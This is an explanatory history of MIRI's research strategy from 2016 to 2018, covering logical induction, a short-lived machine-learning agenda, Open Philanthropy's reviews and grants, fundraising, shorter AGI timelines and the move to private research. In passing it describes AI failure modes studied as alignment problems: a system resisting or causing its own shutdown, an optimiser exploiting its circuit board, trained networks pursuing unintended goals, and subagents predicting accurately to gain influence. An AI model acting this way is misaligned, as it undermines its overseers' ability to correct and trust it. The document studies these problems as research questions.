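# MIRI's strategy updates from Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, 2016 to 2018

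## 2016: two research agendas, plans to grow and an outside review

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It works on AI alignment, or making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and focuses on systems that would reason better than people do. Between 2016 and 2018, its executive director, Nate Soares, and its research communications manager, Rob Bensinger, explained its plans in a series of public posts. Over that period, MIRI went from trying to interest machine learning researchers in its work to keeping most of its new results internal.

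MIRI started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, for several years it mainly wrote for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and co-hosted a conference called the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research. Soares became director in 2015, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder, stayed on as senior researcher.

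Most of the technical work followed a 2014 agenda called agent foundations, which concerns the mathematics of how an idealised agent should reason and make decisions. Its problems include how an agent can model a world that contains the agent itself, and how it can trust a successor more intelligent than it is. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that theory has to come before engineering for a technology this dangerous. They drew an analogy with chess, which Edgar Allan Poe reasoned in 1836 that no machine could play. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, but without the idea of it a programmer could hardly justify confidence in a practical chess program. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent theory for general intelligence,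 and they distrusted testing as a substitute. They cited an experiment in which a search algorithm meant to design an oscillator turned its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

### Logical induction

MIRI's main result of 2016 came out of this agenda. It concerns uncertainty about mathematics, which ordinary probability theory does not allow. If A implies B, the theory requires that Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). Any true mathematical statement follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner must be as sure of every true claim about the digits of pi as it is of 1 + 1 = 2. It must have this certainty before doing any calculation, which is impossible for a reasoner with finite time.

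Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed a standard that a limited reasoner can meet. Picture a market with a share for every mathematical statement. The share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell. Meanwhile a slow process churns out proofs, which settle the shares one by one. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking a limited sum. ("Efficient" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

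Suppose the inductor kept pricing statements like "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents, for digits so far out that nobody has computed them. A trader could sell it shares in ten of these statements for $3.00 and expect to pay out about $1.00 once the digits were known, since about one in ten of the digits computed so far is a 7. By repeating this forever, the trader could make unlimited profit. If the price were 5 cents, the trader would instead buy ten shares for 50 cents and expect them to be worth about $1.00 together. Only a price of around 10 cents removes these profits, so the inductor's probability settles near 10% unless there is some fast method of predicting the digits.

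Soares explained the origin of logical induction in MIRI's *New paper: "Logical induction"* (2016). MIRI already had one simple algorithm that respected logical relations (a program cannot output both 3 and 4) and another that picked up statistical regularities, such as those in the digits of pi. The two turned out to be incompatible, and Scott Garrabrant found logical induction while looking for a single algorithm that did both. The method also lets a reasoner trust its own future beliefs without the usual paradoxes of self-reference, which is directly relevant to trusting successors.

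This work did not produce a usable program. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it wastes computing resources and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. Soares hoped it would improve the understanding of decision theory and of some alignment problems. In a public question session that October, he conceded that it was not a tool for aligning an actual system.

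### A second agenda

Agent foundations took no position on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking, or on how it would work inside. By 2016 deep learning was advancing fast enough that half of MIRI's researchers wanted to study one particular answer. In MIRI's May 2016 announcement Jessica Taylor said that she, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch would spend most of at least the next year asking what would follow if techniques like present-day machine learning led to AGI. The agenda took the name "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (AAMLS). A set of MIRI workshop slides from August 2016 lists its assumptions, among them that AGI might come within 20 years and that it was useful to focus on such short timelines. (Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AGI is built.)

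The aim was an AI that carries out limited tasks, as opposed to one that sets about improving the world at large. Taylor listed eight problems, several with homely examples:

- A classifier learns to recognise tanks from photographs in which every tank sits under cloud and every empty scene is sunny. It should notice that a tank in sunshine is ambiguous, and ask.
- A system that has studied 100 burritos should make more of them without drifting to odd cases, such as tiny burritos that are cheaper to produce.
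- A system told to build a house for a homeless family should know not to pull down the neighbours' houses for materials.
- A system should have no incentive to cause or prevent its own shutdown, even where staying on would help it finish the job.

These problems concern machine learning systems, and they overlapped with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an agenda that Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere published the same summer. MIRI's *New paper: "Alignment for advanced machine learning systems"* (2016) compared the approaches. The Google and OpenAI group started from the long-term problems most applicable to current systems, since those connect most easily to existing research. The agent foundations agenda started from the least understood problems, on the grounds that they need the most work and are most likely to change the overall understanding of alignment.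 AAMLS fell between the two. MIRI renamed the 2014 agent foundations agenda that July to distinguish it from AAMLS. Its original title was "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests".

In MIRI's August 2016 strategy update, Soares ranked three priorities: technical progress, then a larger team, then stronger ties to other researchers. The new AAMLS agenda, led by Taylor, would take about half the research effort. Part of the case for it was Taylor's argument that AGI might well resemble current machine learning. Soares also wanted work that served his first and third priorities together, and one of his several reasons for the agenda was that it could draw the machine learning community into alignment. Taylor had similarly written in May that this research was better suited to collaboration than MIRI's work on logic or game theory.

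The plan was in tension with how Soares described MIRI's speciality in the same update. He said MIRI specialised in the parts of the problem least suited to academic and industry incentives, and he thought almost nobody would work on them without MIRI. Academia and industry were already strongest in machine learning. In the October question session, Taylor answered this objection by saying that the topics in AAMLS were still neglected, and that although others might get to them eventually, good early work could seed the field. Her answer is plausible for 2016, when few people worked on such questions, but it is an argument for moving quickly, and progress on AAMLS was slow. In its review of 2016, published in 2017, MIRI reported relatively little progress on the agenda's topics, partly because the investigations were so new and partly because writing papers and proposals had taken up the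 research time. The agenda ended in 2017.

### Open Philanthropy's review

MIRI's work was hard for donors to judge because it fitted no standard academic field and few people had the background to assess it. Open Philanthropy therefore set up an unusually thorough review before deciding on a grant. It asked MIRI for five noteworthy papers or results from the previous 18 months, favouring newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional hire would contribute. All five belonged to agent foundations. Four technical advisors (Amodei, Olah, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt) reviewed the four written papers, with two advisors on each. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student, all from outside, reviewed the same four. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI risk programme, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance. The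 staff and advisors then met for a day.

The fifth item, logical induction, was the result MIRI valued most, but it got the lightest review. MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked for confidentiality, so only Dewey and Christiano heard it presented and reviewed it, and it never went to an outside reviewer.

Reviewers inside and outside Open Philanthropy found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with one clear exception, a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on getting a theorem-proving program to reason about itself. Open Philanthropy judged the reviewed output to be about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It was more tentative about the agenda's relevance. It thought the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund, though some advisors believed a version of it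 could be valuable if someone pursued it well. The advisors agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the leading AI systems are all products of deep learning, which makes that objection stronger.

All four advisors had also co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and so had publicly chosen a different place to start, which is a reason for some caution about their judgement of relevance. It gives little reason to doubt their judgement of progress, which the outside reviewers shared. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) quotes one of those reviewers: "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities".

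Soares accepted that two of the papers were not compelling on their own, but he was interested in the clash between their methods, which had led to logical induction. He also agreed that people would probably not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. He thought the real disagreement was over how hard alignment would be without that understanding, and whether basic research could change which kind of powerful AI came first. He expected alignment to be very hard in that case, and he thought changing which kind came first was easier than the advisors did. Someone who disagrees with him on either point has much less reason to fund agent foundations, however good the papers are.

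Before the reviews came in, MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without far more discussion than they had time for, however well the research was going. Soares had put the chance that outside reviewers would call one of the papers good at 8%, and 20% for another. The forecast came true, but this is weak evidence either way, because a group would make the same forecast whether its ideas were deep but hard to convey or simply thin. Gregory Lewis, a critic who argued the point with Soares that autumn, thought thin ideas were more likely. Dewey had worked with MIRI before and had put in his 100 hours, so if he remained unconvinced, Lewis thought the research was the likelier explanation. Soares blamed his own explanations, saying he had let the conversation focus on which specific failure each piece of theory would prevent, when MIRI mostly did not choose its problems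 that way.

The grant was $500,000 for one year. Open Philanthropy had considered about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers, and decided against it because of its doubts about agent foundations. It gave several reasons for paying anything at all:

- It was unsure of its own assessment, and Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.
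- MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was doing so.
- Supporting it would add researchers, and an unusually pessimistic point of view, to a tiny field.

Open Philanthropy had not reviewed AAMLS properly, because so little work on it existed, and hoped it might prove better than the older agenda. But it doubted that MIRI had any special advantage there, because Taylor was the only staff member with much hands-on machine learning experience. It also thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had put some mainstream AI researchers off the subject, which was awkward because MIRI had just made ties with such researchers a priority.

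### The autumn fundraiser and two donors

MIRI's autumn 2016 fundraiser opened on September 16, ten days after the grant announcement, with a basic goal of $750,000. The organisation had seven technical staff and a budget of about $1.75 million. Soares wanted to grow to 13 to 17 technical staff, at $3–4 million a year.

His case to donors built on the disagreement with Open Philanthropy. He described all possible designs for a smarter-than-human AI as an enormous space, with the designs that anyone could align in a small region of it. He argued that an additional researcher would be most useful in helping to ensure that the first general systems fell within that region. He thought they were unlikely to do so unless their developers understood how the systems reasoned. In his hopeful scenario, researchers would first align limited systems, just powerful enough to help prevent AI disasters,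 and leave the full problem until there was time to be careful.

In the October question session, *Ask MIRI Anything* (2016), Taylor said that most AI researchers ask how to build a practical system that achieves some outcome, while MIRI asks how one would achieve the outcome given some capability, such as unlimited computing power. Soares denied that AAMLS was a change of strategy. He had named five large open problems the year before and counted logical induction as serious progress on two of them, maybe three. He would have lost confidence in the approach if no result of that quality had appeared within five years. Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, raised a concern that became much more important later. He said that designs for AI that people can align might also show others how to build misaligned AI, and that MIRI would have to be more careful with results of that kind.

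The fundraiser closed on October 31 with $589,248 from 251 donors, about $160,000 short of its target. In MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), Soares guessed that more people than usual were waiting until the end of the year to give, though he could not rule out a real fall in support. His guess proved right, as late gifts closed the gap by December 22. MIRI later put its December income at about $430,000, more than in December of either of the previous two years, when it had been running winter fundraisers. Its total for 2016 was $2,285,200, up 44% on 2015, and the Open Philanthropy grant made up a large part of the increase.

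Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made his first donation to MIRI late in the year. He was not convinced by anyone's agenda, including agent foundations, and thought the field should back several. A few years earlier he had thought it more urgent to build an academic field with links to mainstream AI research, which MIRI was badly placed to do. By now others were doing that, and they were short of people more than money, whereas MIRI had candidates it could not afford to try out. He guessed that this made MIRI 5 to 20 times as attractive, relative to other technical safety work, when allocating money as when allocating labour. He also thought the comparison with an unsupervised graduate student was unfair, because it gave too little credit for turning vague problems into mathematical ones.

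On this reasoning, MIRI is worth funding because it does work that others will not, which is an argument against AAMLS. Larks, who writes an annual review of AI safety organisations for donors under a pseudonym, had recommended MIRI in 2016, largely for logical induction, but thought the announced move towards machine learning was a mistake. A year later Larks was less worried, after finding that most of what MIRI had published since then was still on agent foundations.

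## 2017: shorter timelines and the first deliberately non-public research

In April 2017 MIRI announced that its senior staff now thought AGI more likely to arrive soon than they had a year or two earlier. Bensinger wrote the announcement, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), and credited its ideas to Soares, who still set the organisation's strategy. He gave four pieces of evidence, from a list he called far from exhaustive:

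- AI research was becoming more exciting and better funded, which would probably attract more of the most talented people.
- More researchers were taking general intelligence seriously as a topic, and leading groups such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's laboratory FAIR had made AGI their stated goal.
- Research groups associated with AGI were showing clearer signs of profitability.
- AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had gone within months from being unable to beat the weakest human professionals to dominating the best.

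The first three concern how much effort would go into building AGI, and only AlphaGo bears on how hard AGI is to build. Bensinger did not regard AlphaGo as a large conceptual advance. MIRI was impressed by how few obstacles existing techniques had met when DeepMind scaled them up to a game that demands so much pattern recognition. It therefore lowered its estimate of how many breakthroughs AI would need to rival people in other areas. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so AlphaGo's success is limited evidence about tasks that have neither.

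MIRI's researchers had no consensus on timelines, but on average they gave "moderately higher probability" to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. Collectively, they still gave medium-to-high probability to AGI not arriving by then.

As of December 2026, MIRI seems to have been right to move toward shorter timelines. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress. The arrival date of AGI is still in dispute. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected AGI in 2050 if it comes this century, though the survey used a demanding definition of AGI and closed in May, five months before Todd wrote.

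MIRI concluded that if AGI is near, there is less time for important new organisations to appear, so existing groups will have more influence and good relations with them matter more. It also concluded that research would then have to pay off sooner, and that AGI would be more likely to share features with present-day machine learning.

After "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out in 2016, MIRI cut back its general outreach to AI researchers and spent more time on those it knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind. By April 2017 it had a joint research project with DeepMind. Soares handed much of his administrative work to Bourgon and much of the public communication to Bensinger, which left him more time for research.

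### Keeping exploratory work private

MIRI also planned to spend the year on some new research directions that it described as very preliminary. It did not know how much they might overlap with capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful, so it decided to keep this work private until at least late 2017.

Bensinger gave two main reasons for keeping research private. Publishing could bring AGI slightly closer, leaving less time for alignment research. Privacy would also spare researchers from thinking through the safety trade-offs of every new result. He mentioned that writing for outsiders takes time, but conceded that the benefits of writing a paper often outweigh the time spent.

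MIRI had done unpublished research before, on a smaller scale. It presented the 2017 decision as provisional and planned to reconsider that autumn how much exploratory work to do and whether to make some of it public. The practice continued past the autumn and grew into the general policy that MIRI explained in November 2018.

### Progress scores

Soares predicted how much progress MIRI would make in its public research in 2017, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). Each score reflects the largest single result in an area, so ten modest results count the same as one modest result. The outcomes come from MIRI's (2018) review of the year, published late, in November 2018.

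| Research area in April 2017 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017, predicted | 2017, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction (later "embedded world-models") | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection (later "robust delegation") | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Error tolerance | 1 | 1 | 1 | no separate score |
| Value specification | 1 | 2 | 1 | no separate score |

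The first area covers reasoning about unproved mathematics and a world that contains the reasoner. It received a 5 for 2016, the year of logical induction. Vingean reflection is the problem of how an agent can trust a more capable one whose reasoning it cannot simulate. Error tolerance includes getting a system to accept correction, and value specification is about giving it the intended goals.

The outcomes do not correspond exactly to the predictions, because Scott Garrabrant had reorganised the categories in the meantime. According to the April post, MIRI had predicted a 5 for logical uncertainty and a 1 for Vingean reflection in 2016, but MIRI's review lists both predictions as 3. MIRI says in a note that it edited the predictions to match the new terminology, but that does not obviously explain why the numbers changed. The review also omits the weak scores for error tolerance and value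 specification. MIRI had moved much of that work into robust delegation, but the review lists only Vingean reflection's earlier figures of 3 and 4 under the new category.

Robust delegation was the only area that did much better than MIRI had predicted. MIRI cited significant progress on "tiling", the question of how an agent can build successors it has reason to trust. It also cited clearer thinking about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a poor guide once someone optimises for it. MIRI was grading its own work, so the table is better evidence of its expectations than of the quality of the results.

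Some of the year's work fell outside the five areas. Taylor, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat were studying how a reasoning procedure can produce subagents with goals of their own. Their example was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and favours the shorter ones. Some of those programs might contain agents, which could predict accurately for a while to gain influence. MIRI later called this topic subsystem alignment, and counted the turn towards it among its more significant research shifts of 2017.

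### The end of AAMLS

Soares predicted only limited progress in error tolerance and value specification, the two areas that contained most of the work in AAMLS, even though the April forecast should have helped an agenda built around present-day machine learning. Taylor and LaVictoire left a few months later. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported their departure and the arrival of four researchers: Eisenstat, Marcello Herreshoff, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski.

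In its review, MIRI wrote that it still considered the AAMLS problems highly important but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other research. MIRI also said that the agenda's researchers had left on good terms for other projects. The low predictions came before these departures, so the departures are probably not the whole explanation. MIRI was now responding to shorter timelines with the unpublished exploratory work, for which it was hiring software engineers to build and test ideas related to machine learning.

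### Dewey's critique and a larger grant

That summer Daniel Dewey, who had taken part in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, explained why he still expected little from MIRI's theoretical work. *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017) discusses the core of agent foundations, the attempt to describe completely, and from first principles, how an agent should reason and decide. Dewey had often come away from conversations with MIRI without crisp reasons for doing this work, so he wrote out the most convincing case he could. The case is roughly that advanced AI will have a huge impact, and that with many plausible systems people will be unable to intervene after a certain point. On this argument, developers who lack a satisfying description of how such a system should reason will make many mistakes in designing it, and even minor mistakes are likely to be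 catastrophic, so they need the description before they design the system.

Dewey agreed that some mistakes would be catastrophic and that developers need some account of what their system is doing. He doubted that MIRI's theory would provide that account, and gave the theory about a 25% chance of applying to early advanced AI. He knew of no case where a complete description of this kind had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. The nearest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. The most he had heard about its usefulness was that two accomplished researchers found it a good source of inspiration.

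He also saw the fact that so few AI researchers had taken up the theory as evidence against it, though MIRI's decision theory was a possible counterexample to this reasoning. Most philosophers ignored it, but he was fairly sure it was a significant advance in philosophy, mainly because a few philosophers who had studied it closely thought so. He knew of no comparable support among AI researchers for the rest of the theory. Given these doubts, he gave about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help to build aligned AI if people did little other alignment research.

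The figure fell to 10% once Dewey allowed for other research. The alternative he favoured drew heavily on Paul Christiano's work, and involved training a system to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval. Christiano argued that such a system would not need a perfect model of what people want. Even with a crude model, it could tell that people do not want to be killed or manipulated, and if it consulted its users and did not manipulate them, they could correct its remaining mistakes. Training on human demonstrations and feedback has since become standard for language models, so Dewey was right that it would suit the systems people went on to build. He was less sure that it would keep much more capable systems aligned.

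Soares replied in the comments that this was a decent summary of MIRI's reasons, but he corrected the point about minor mistakes. He worried about early design choices that look small but make the system extremely hard to align later. He did not think an AGI's code had to be free of bugs or proven safe. He compared these choices to the decision in the early 1970s to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the start. That decision was still a major source of security flaws decades later.

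Soares also thought that a serious flaw would most likely result in a system that did not work. He thought a careful team might also see that its system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in any reasonable time. This brings the two men closer than Dewey's summary suggests. Dewey expected at least some informative failures in early systems, and hoped researchers would learn from them that they needed better theory. The failure in Soares's second scenario is also visible, but it comes too late to start on the theory. Dewey's view is stronger if developers will have years to respond to early failures.

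One commenter objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because far fewer people had criticised it. Christiano agreed that this was fair, but said his ideas were easier to criticise usefully because he was already writing code. He also thought many of the problems with his ideas would reappear in MIRI's work, since logical inductors have reliability problems much like those of machine learning. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, still described MIRI's approach as one of the most controversial in AI safety.

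Dewey thought MIRI was already about the right size for this kind of work, and he was ambivalent about paying for more of it. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years in October 2017, aiming to cover about half its budget. Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017). First, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had reviewed logical induction very positively, and Open Philanthropy had previously found no one with comparable credentials who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's research. Second, it had made several other grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like such a strong endorsement.

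No outside expert had assessed logical induction in 2016, so the new review filled a gap, though it was one person's opinion. Open Philanthropy wrote that its advisors' views on balance left it sceptical, but it now saw a more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That is a reasonable basis for funding something unusual, and it is compatible with Dewey's 10%. But the evidence came from a published piece of theory, and the grant, being for general support, would also pay for the new exploratory work.

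### From a good future back to present research

In April MIRI had promised a fuller explanation of its view of the strategic landscape. An outline appeared in December, when MIRI (2017) launched its annual fundraiser. It started from the outcome it wanted, asked what the likeliest route to it would be, and repeated the question until it reached something people could do now:

1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future would be, and brings it about.
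2. To avoid locking in a mistaken idea of that future, people first need a stable period in which to gain knowledge and judgement.
3. Before that, someone has to end the "acute risk period", in which AGI threatens to cause a catastrophe and forces decisions under time pressure.
4. Ending it requires some new technology that reduces the risk.
5. The likeliest way to get this technology soon enough is to have early AGI systems carry out a small set of science and engineering tasks.
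6. This requires a "minimal aligned AGI".
7. Such a system would come from a trustworthy project that is far enough ahead to spend time on safety, and that understands well how its system works.
8. For that understanding to be possible, leading researchers must deliberately steer towards kinds of AGI that people can understand and align.

"Minimal" refers to the system's capabilities. MIRI expected alignment to be very difficult and thought every extra ability would make it harder, so it wanted a system that could do just enough to end the period of risk. Bensinger added a note to clarify that the phrase does not mean "minimally aligned" and that developers should still make alignment their top priority and over-engineer for safety.

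To reach the understanding in step 7, developers would have to be able to explain what all of the system's advanced computation is doing, much as the designers of secure software can explain why it has no unforeseen vulnerabilities. They could make only changes that preserved this ability. MIRI aimed its own research at step 8. By reducing its confusion about reasoning and decision-making, it hoped to learn which approaches to AGI would allow such an explanation, and to share what it learned with leading developers.

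The chain describes the most likely route to success, if there is one, but it is not a prediction that events will go this way. MIRI thought less likely routes deserved some resources too. A plan like this can be worth following even if it will probably fail, but each step has to be achievable.

Step 7 was one obvious weakness, because MIRI did not believe that any existing project met its conditions, which included strong security, trustworthy leadership and keeping research closed. Steps 4 and 5 are hard to assess because MIRI did not name the technology. It would have to stop every other group from causing a catastrophe with AGI, which would give a single project great power over the rest of the world. The chain of steps relies almost entirely on the project's good character to handle the politics of that power.

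Step 8 looks weakest in hindsight. It required the leading developers to choose methods that would help them understand their systems, and MIRI could influence them mainly through its research, some of which it was now keeping private. Shorter timelines also left less time to change the field's direction. MIRI expected that most kinds of AGI could not be aligned after the fact without a delay of several years. The leading developers went on to scale up deep learning, and in 2026 they cannot give anything like the full account of their systems that step 7 requires.

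### Hiring and money

MIRI had mostly looked for researchers who could work independently on theory, and they were hard to find. For the exploratory work, it also wanted software engineers to run experiments. In December it announced a plan to hire around ten research staff over two years, most of them engineers. The first two were Jesse Liptrap, who had worked at Google, and Nick Tarleton, the former lead architect of a search startup. If hiring went to plan, the budget would rise to $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019.

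Money was no longer the main constraint. MIRI raised $5,849,500 in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total. According to the MIRI review, about 42% came in cryptocurrency, whose price was rising sharply. An anonymous donor gave $1.01 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave about $765,000. Open Philanthropy's first payment added $1.25 million. The number of donors rose by 38% to 745. Without the cryptocurrency, MIRI would have raised about $3.4 million, still one and a half times the previous year's figure, but it could not expect such a windfall every year.

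The December fundraiser brought in double its highest target of $1.25 million. MIRI had told long-standing supporters that because its finances were so secure, this might be a better year than usual to give to other projects, though it knew of none where it thought extra money would do more good. It spent just under $2.1 million in 2017, less than its April estimate of $2.25 million, mainly because the AAMLS researchers had left. A year later, MIRI (2018) estimated its 2018 spending at $3.5 million, the level it had planned for 2019.

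## November 2018: deconfusion as the goal, and what became of the new research

On November 22, 2018, MIRI published "2018 Update: Our New Research Directions" under Soares's name, though he noted that several colleagues had written parts of it. Soares described the purpose of MIRI's private research, its main themes and the people MIRI wanted to hire. He kept the technical details private, and much of the post defends that choice.

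Soares called the purpose deconfusion, meaning research that lets people think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His first example was infinity. As a ten-year-old he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that 8 equals 0. In his view, the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. In the late nineteenth century Georg Cantor supplied the missing idea: two collections are the same size if you can pair off their members with none left over. If you add eight new items to the endless list 1, 2, 3 and so on, you can pair the new items with the numbers 1 to 8, the old 1 with 9, the old 2 with 10, and so on. Nothing is left over, so the list is no bigger than before. Subtraction has no single answer here, because taking one infinite collection from another can leave nothing, eight items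 or infinitely many. Soares's point was that once one person is less confused, others can be too, so a student can learn this without being as good a mathematician as Cantor.

The second example comes from physics. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by following an intuition that he could convey only in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read them and expressed the intuition in a few equations that anyone with the training could use. Soares thought most of MIRI's research was, at best, like Faraday's notes. Even logical induction, MIRI's 2016 theory of uncertainty about mathematics, mattered to him mainly as a sign that MIRI was less confused than before.

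### Why the concepts had to come first

Soares argued that if AI becomes much smarter than people, it will apply enormous force to whatever its developers aim it at, and that the greater the force, the more precisely they must aim. He suspected that existing ideas of "optimization" and "aiming" were too vague for this, even among researchers who cared a lot about safety. He thought so partly because he had to take care to avoid nonsense when explaining the two words himself.

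Soares thought this was urgent because people could build AGI by trial and error without the missing concepts, since evolution produced human minds that way. Evolution selected for passing on genes but produced brains that pursue other things, which merely used to go along with passing on genes. People eat ice cream, play video games and use birth control. He feared a similar result from gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which makes many small adjustments that each reduce the network's error. A network trained for one goal might end up pursuing another. He concluded that researchers should get the concepts right before anyone reached AGI without them.

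Soares gave reasoning "about the real world" as one example of a concept that nobody had right. Some alignment problems seem to arise only when a system reasons this way. Deep Blue and AlphaGo reason about a chess or Go board, and they would not try to take over the world however much computing power they had. The concept cannot require that the possibilities a system considers include the exact truth, because ancient people reasoned well without knowing that physical equations describe the universe. Perhaps the system has to contain a small model of all of reality, but that does not explain why a hunter-gatherer's idea of a forest full of spirits counts as such a model and a chessboard does not. Soares had no answer and suspected that these were the wrong questions.

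The claim that people could approach AGI without a theory of what they were building has held up well, since the leading systems of 2026 came from scaling up deep learning. If present concepts are too vague, better ones would help, but that doesn't show that a small group can find them in time. Soares argued that it could, citing MIRI's own record and the history of science, but his historical examples are all successes. Faraday is famous partly because later physicists showed that he was right, and few people remember the researchers whose private intuitions led nowhere. Ben Pace, commenting on the forum LessWrong under Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), supported the new policy but wondered whether this account of how insights arise might itself be confused.

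Faraday's intuition also led him to effects that other people could reproduce, before Maxwell's equations existed. MIRI had much less to show. Soares conceded that for now the case for its progress had to rest mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Even the published work was hard to judge because, according to the donor guide *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* (2018), it rarely has an immediate application. MIRI also thought it might have much less time than progress took in the historical examples. Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction in 1831 and Maxwell published his theory in the 1860s, while Archimedes, another of Soares's examples, anticipated parts of calculus by nearly two thousand years.

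People still disagree about whether this kind of research is worthwhile. *What just happened*, a retrospective on the alignment field by a researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018, defends it on the grounds that science advances through new concepts, but accepts that their quality is often hard to judge at the time. In the comments, a sceptic suggested that intelligence may be too complicated for a theory as neat as those in physics. A defender replied that people could have said the same about physics before Newton, or about life before Darwin. Another commenter, who had helped create some of the mathematics, called agent foundations an extremely fun field with little connection to the AI systems now being developed.

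### Embedded agency

MIRI continued its agent foundations research alongside the new projects, and from 2018 it described the older work as the study of "embedded agency". Most formal models of an agent place it outside its environment. A chess program, for instance, receives a position and returns a move, but is not itself on the board. A real AI system is part of the world it reasons about, and smaller than that world. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Scott Garrabrant sorted the resulting problems into embedded world-models, decision theory, robust delegation (handing a task to a more capable agent) and subsystem alignment (keeping a system's parts from working against each other). In decision theory, for example, an agent needs to compare what would happen under each of its options to choose well. But if its own code determines which option it takes, it is unclear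 what it means to ask what would happen if it took another.

Garrabrant expected modest progress on world-models and decision theory in 2018 and weak-to-modest progress in the other areas. His forecasts left out research that MIRI did not expect to publish soon, including the new projects.

His post also explains a puzzle in MIRI's earlier progress scores. For 2016, MIRI had expected little progress on Vingean reflection and much more on error tolerance and value specification, but the opposite happened. Once Garrabrant had combined most of this work under robust delegation, the two mistakes cancelled out and the forecast looked accurate, which MIRI acknowledged was misleading. Under the old headings, error tolerance scored 2 for 2017 and value specification scored 1, so the areas closest to AAMLS made about as little progress as Soares had predicted.

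### The new research and the people hired for it

The new research grew out of ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Fallenstein had begun an early version of it around 2015. Soares described three broad themes.

The most ambitious was a search for an alternative to gradient descent. Gradient descent can train a network for almost any task, but the result is a huge collection of numbers that nobody chose and people struggle to interpret. MIRI wanted an equally broad method whose results people could understand and align from the start. MIRI was not trying to match machine learning's speed or efficiency, and Soares said its methods would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. He thought making current systems more robust would not be enough, because an AGI built on similar principles would still be "too opaque to align in practice".

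The second theme was to find parts of thinking that could be made very transparent. MIRI did not want to return to hand-written rules, which had often made older AI programs easy to follow. It also did not want to abandon the kind of processing found in neural networks, where individual numbers need not stand for recognisable ideas. The third theme was to run experiments on alignment problems deeper than any yet put into a computer environment.

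Much of the code was in Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers. Every piece of a Haskell program has a type, which specifies what kind of data it takes in and gives out, and the compiler rejects a program whose pieces do not fit together. Some languages also have "dependent types", which can express much more exact requirements, such as that a function must return a list of the same length as the one it received. If the program passes the check, the programmer has in effect proved that it meets the requirement. MIRI (2019) listed experience with such systems as useful for its work. Type checking gave engineers clear feedback, but it can only test a program against requirements that someone has already written down, and Soares thought nobody yet knew how to state the requirements for alignment precisely.

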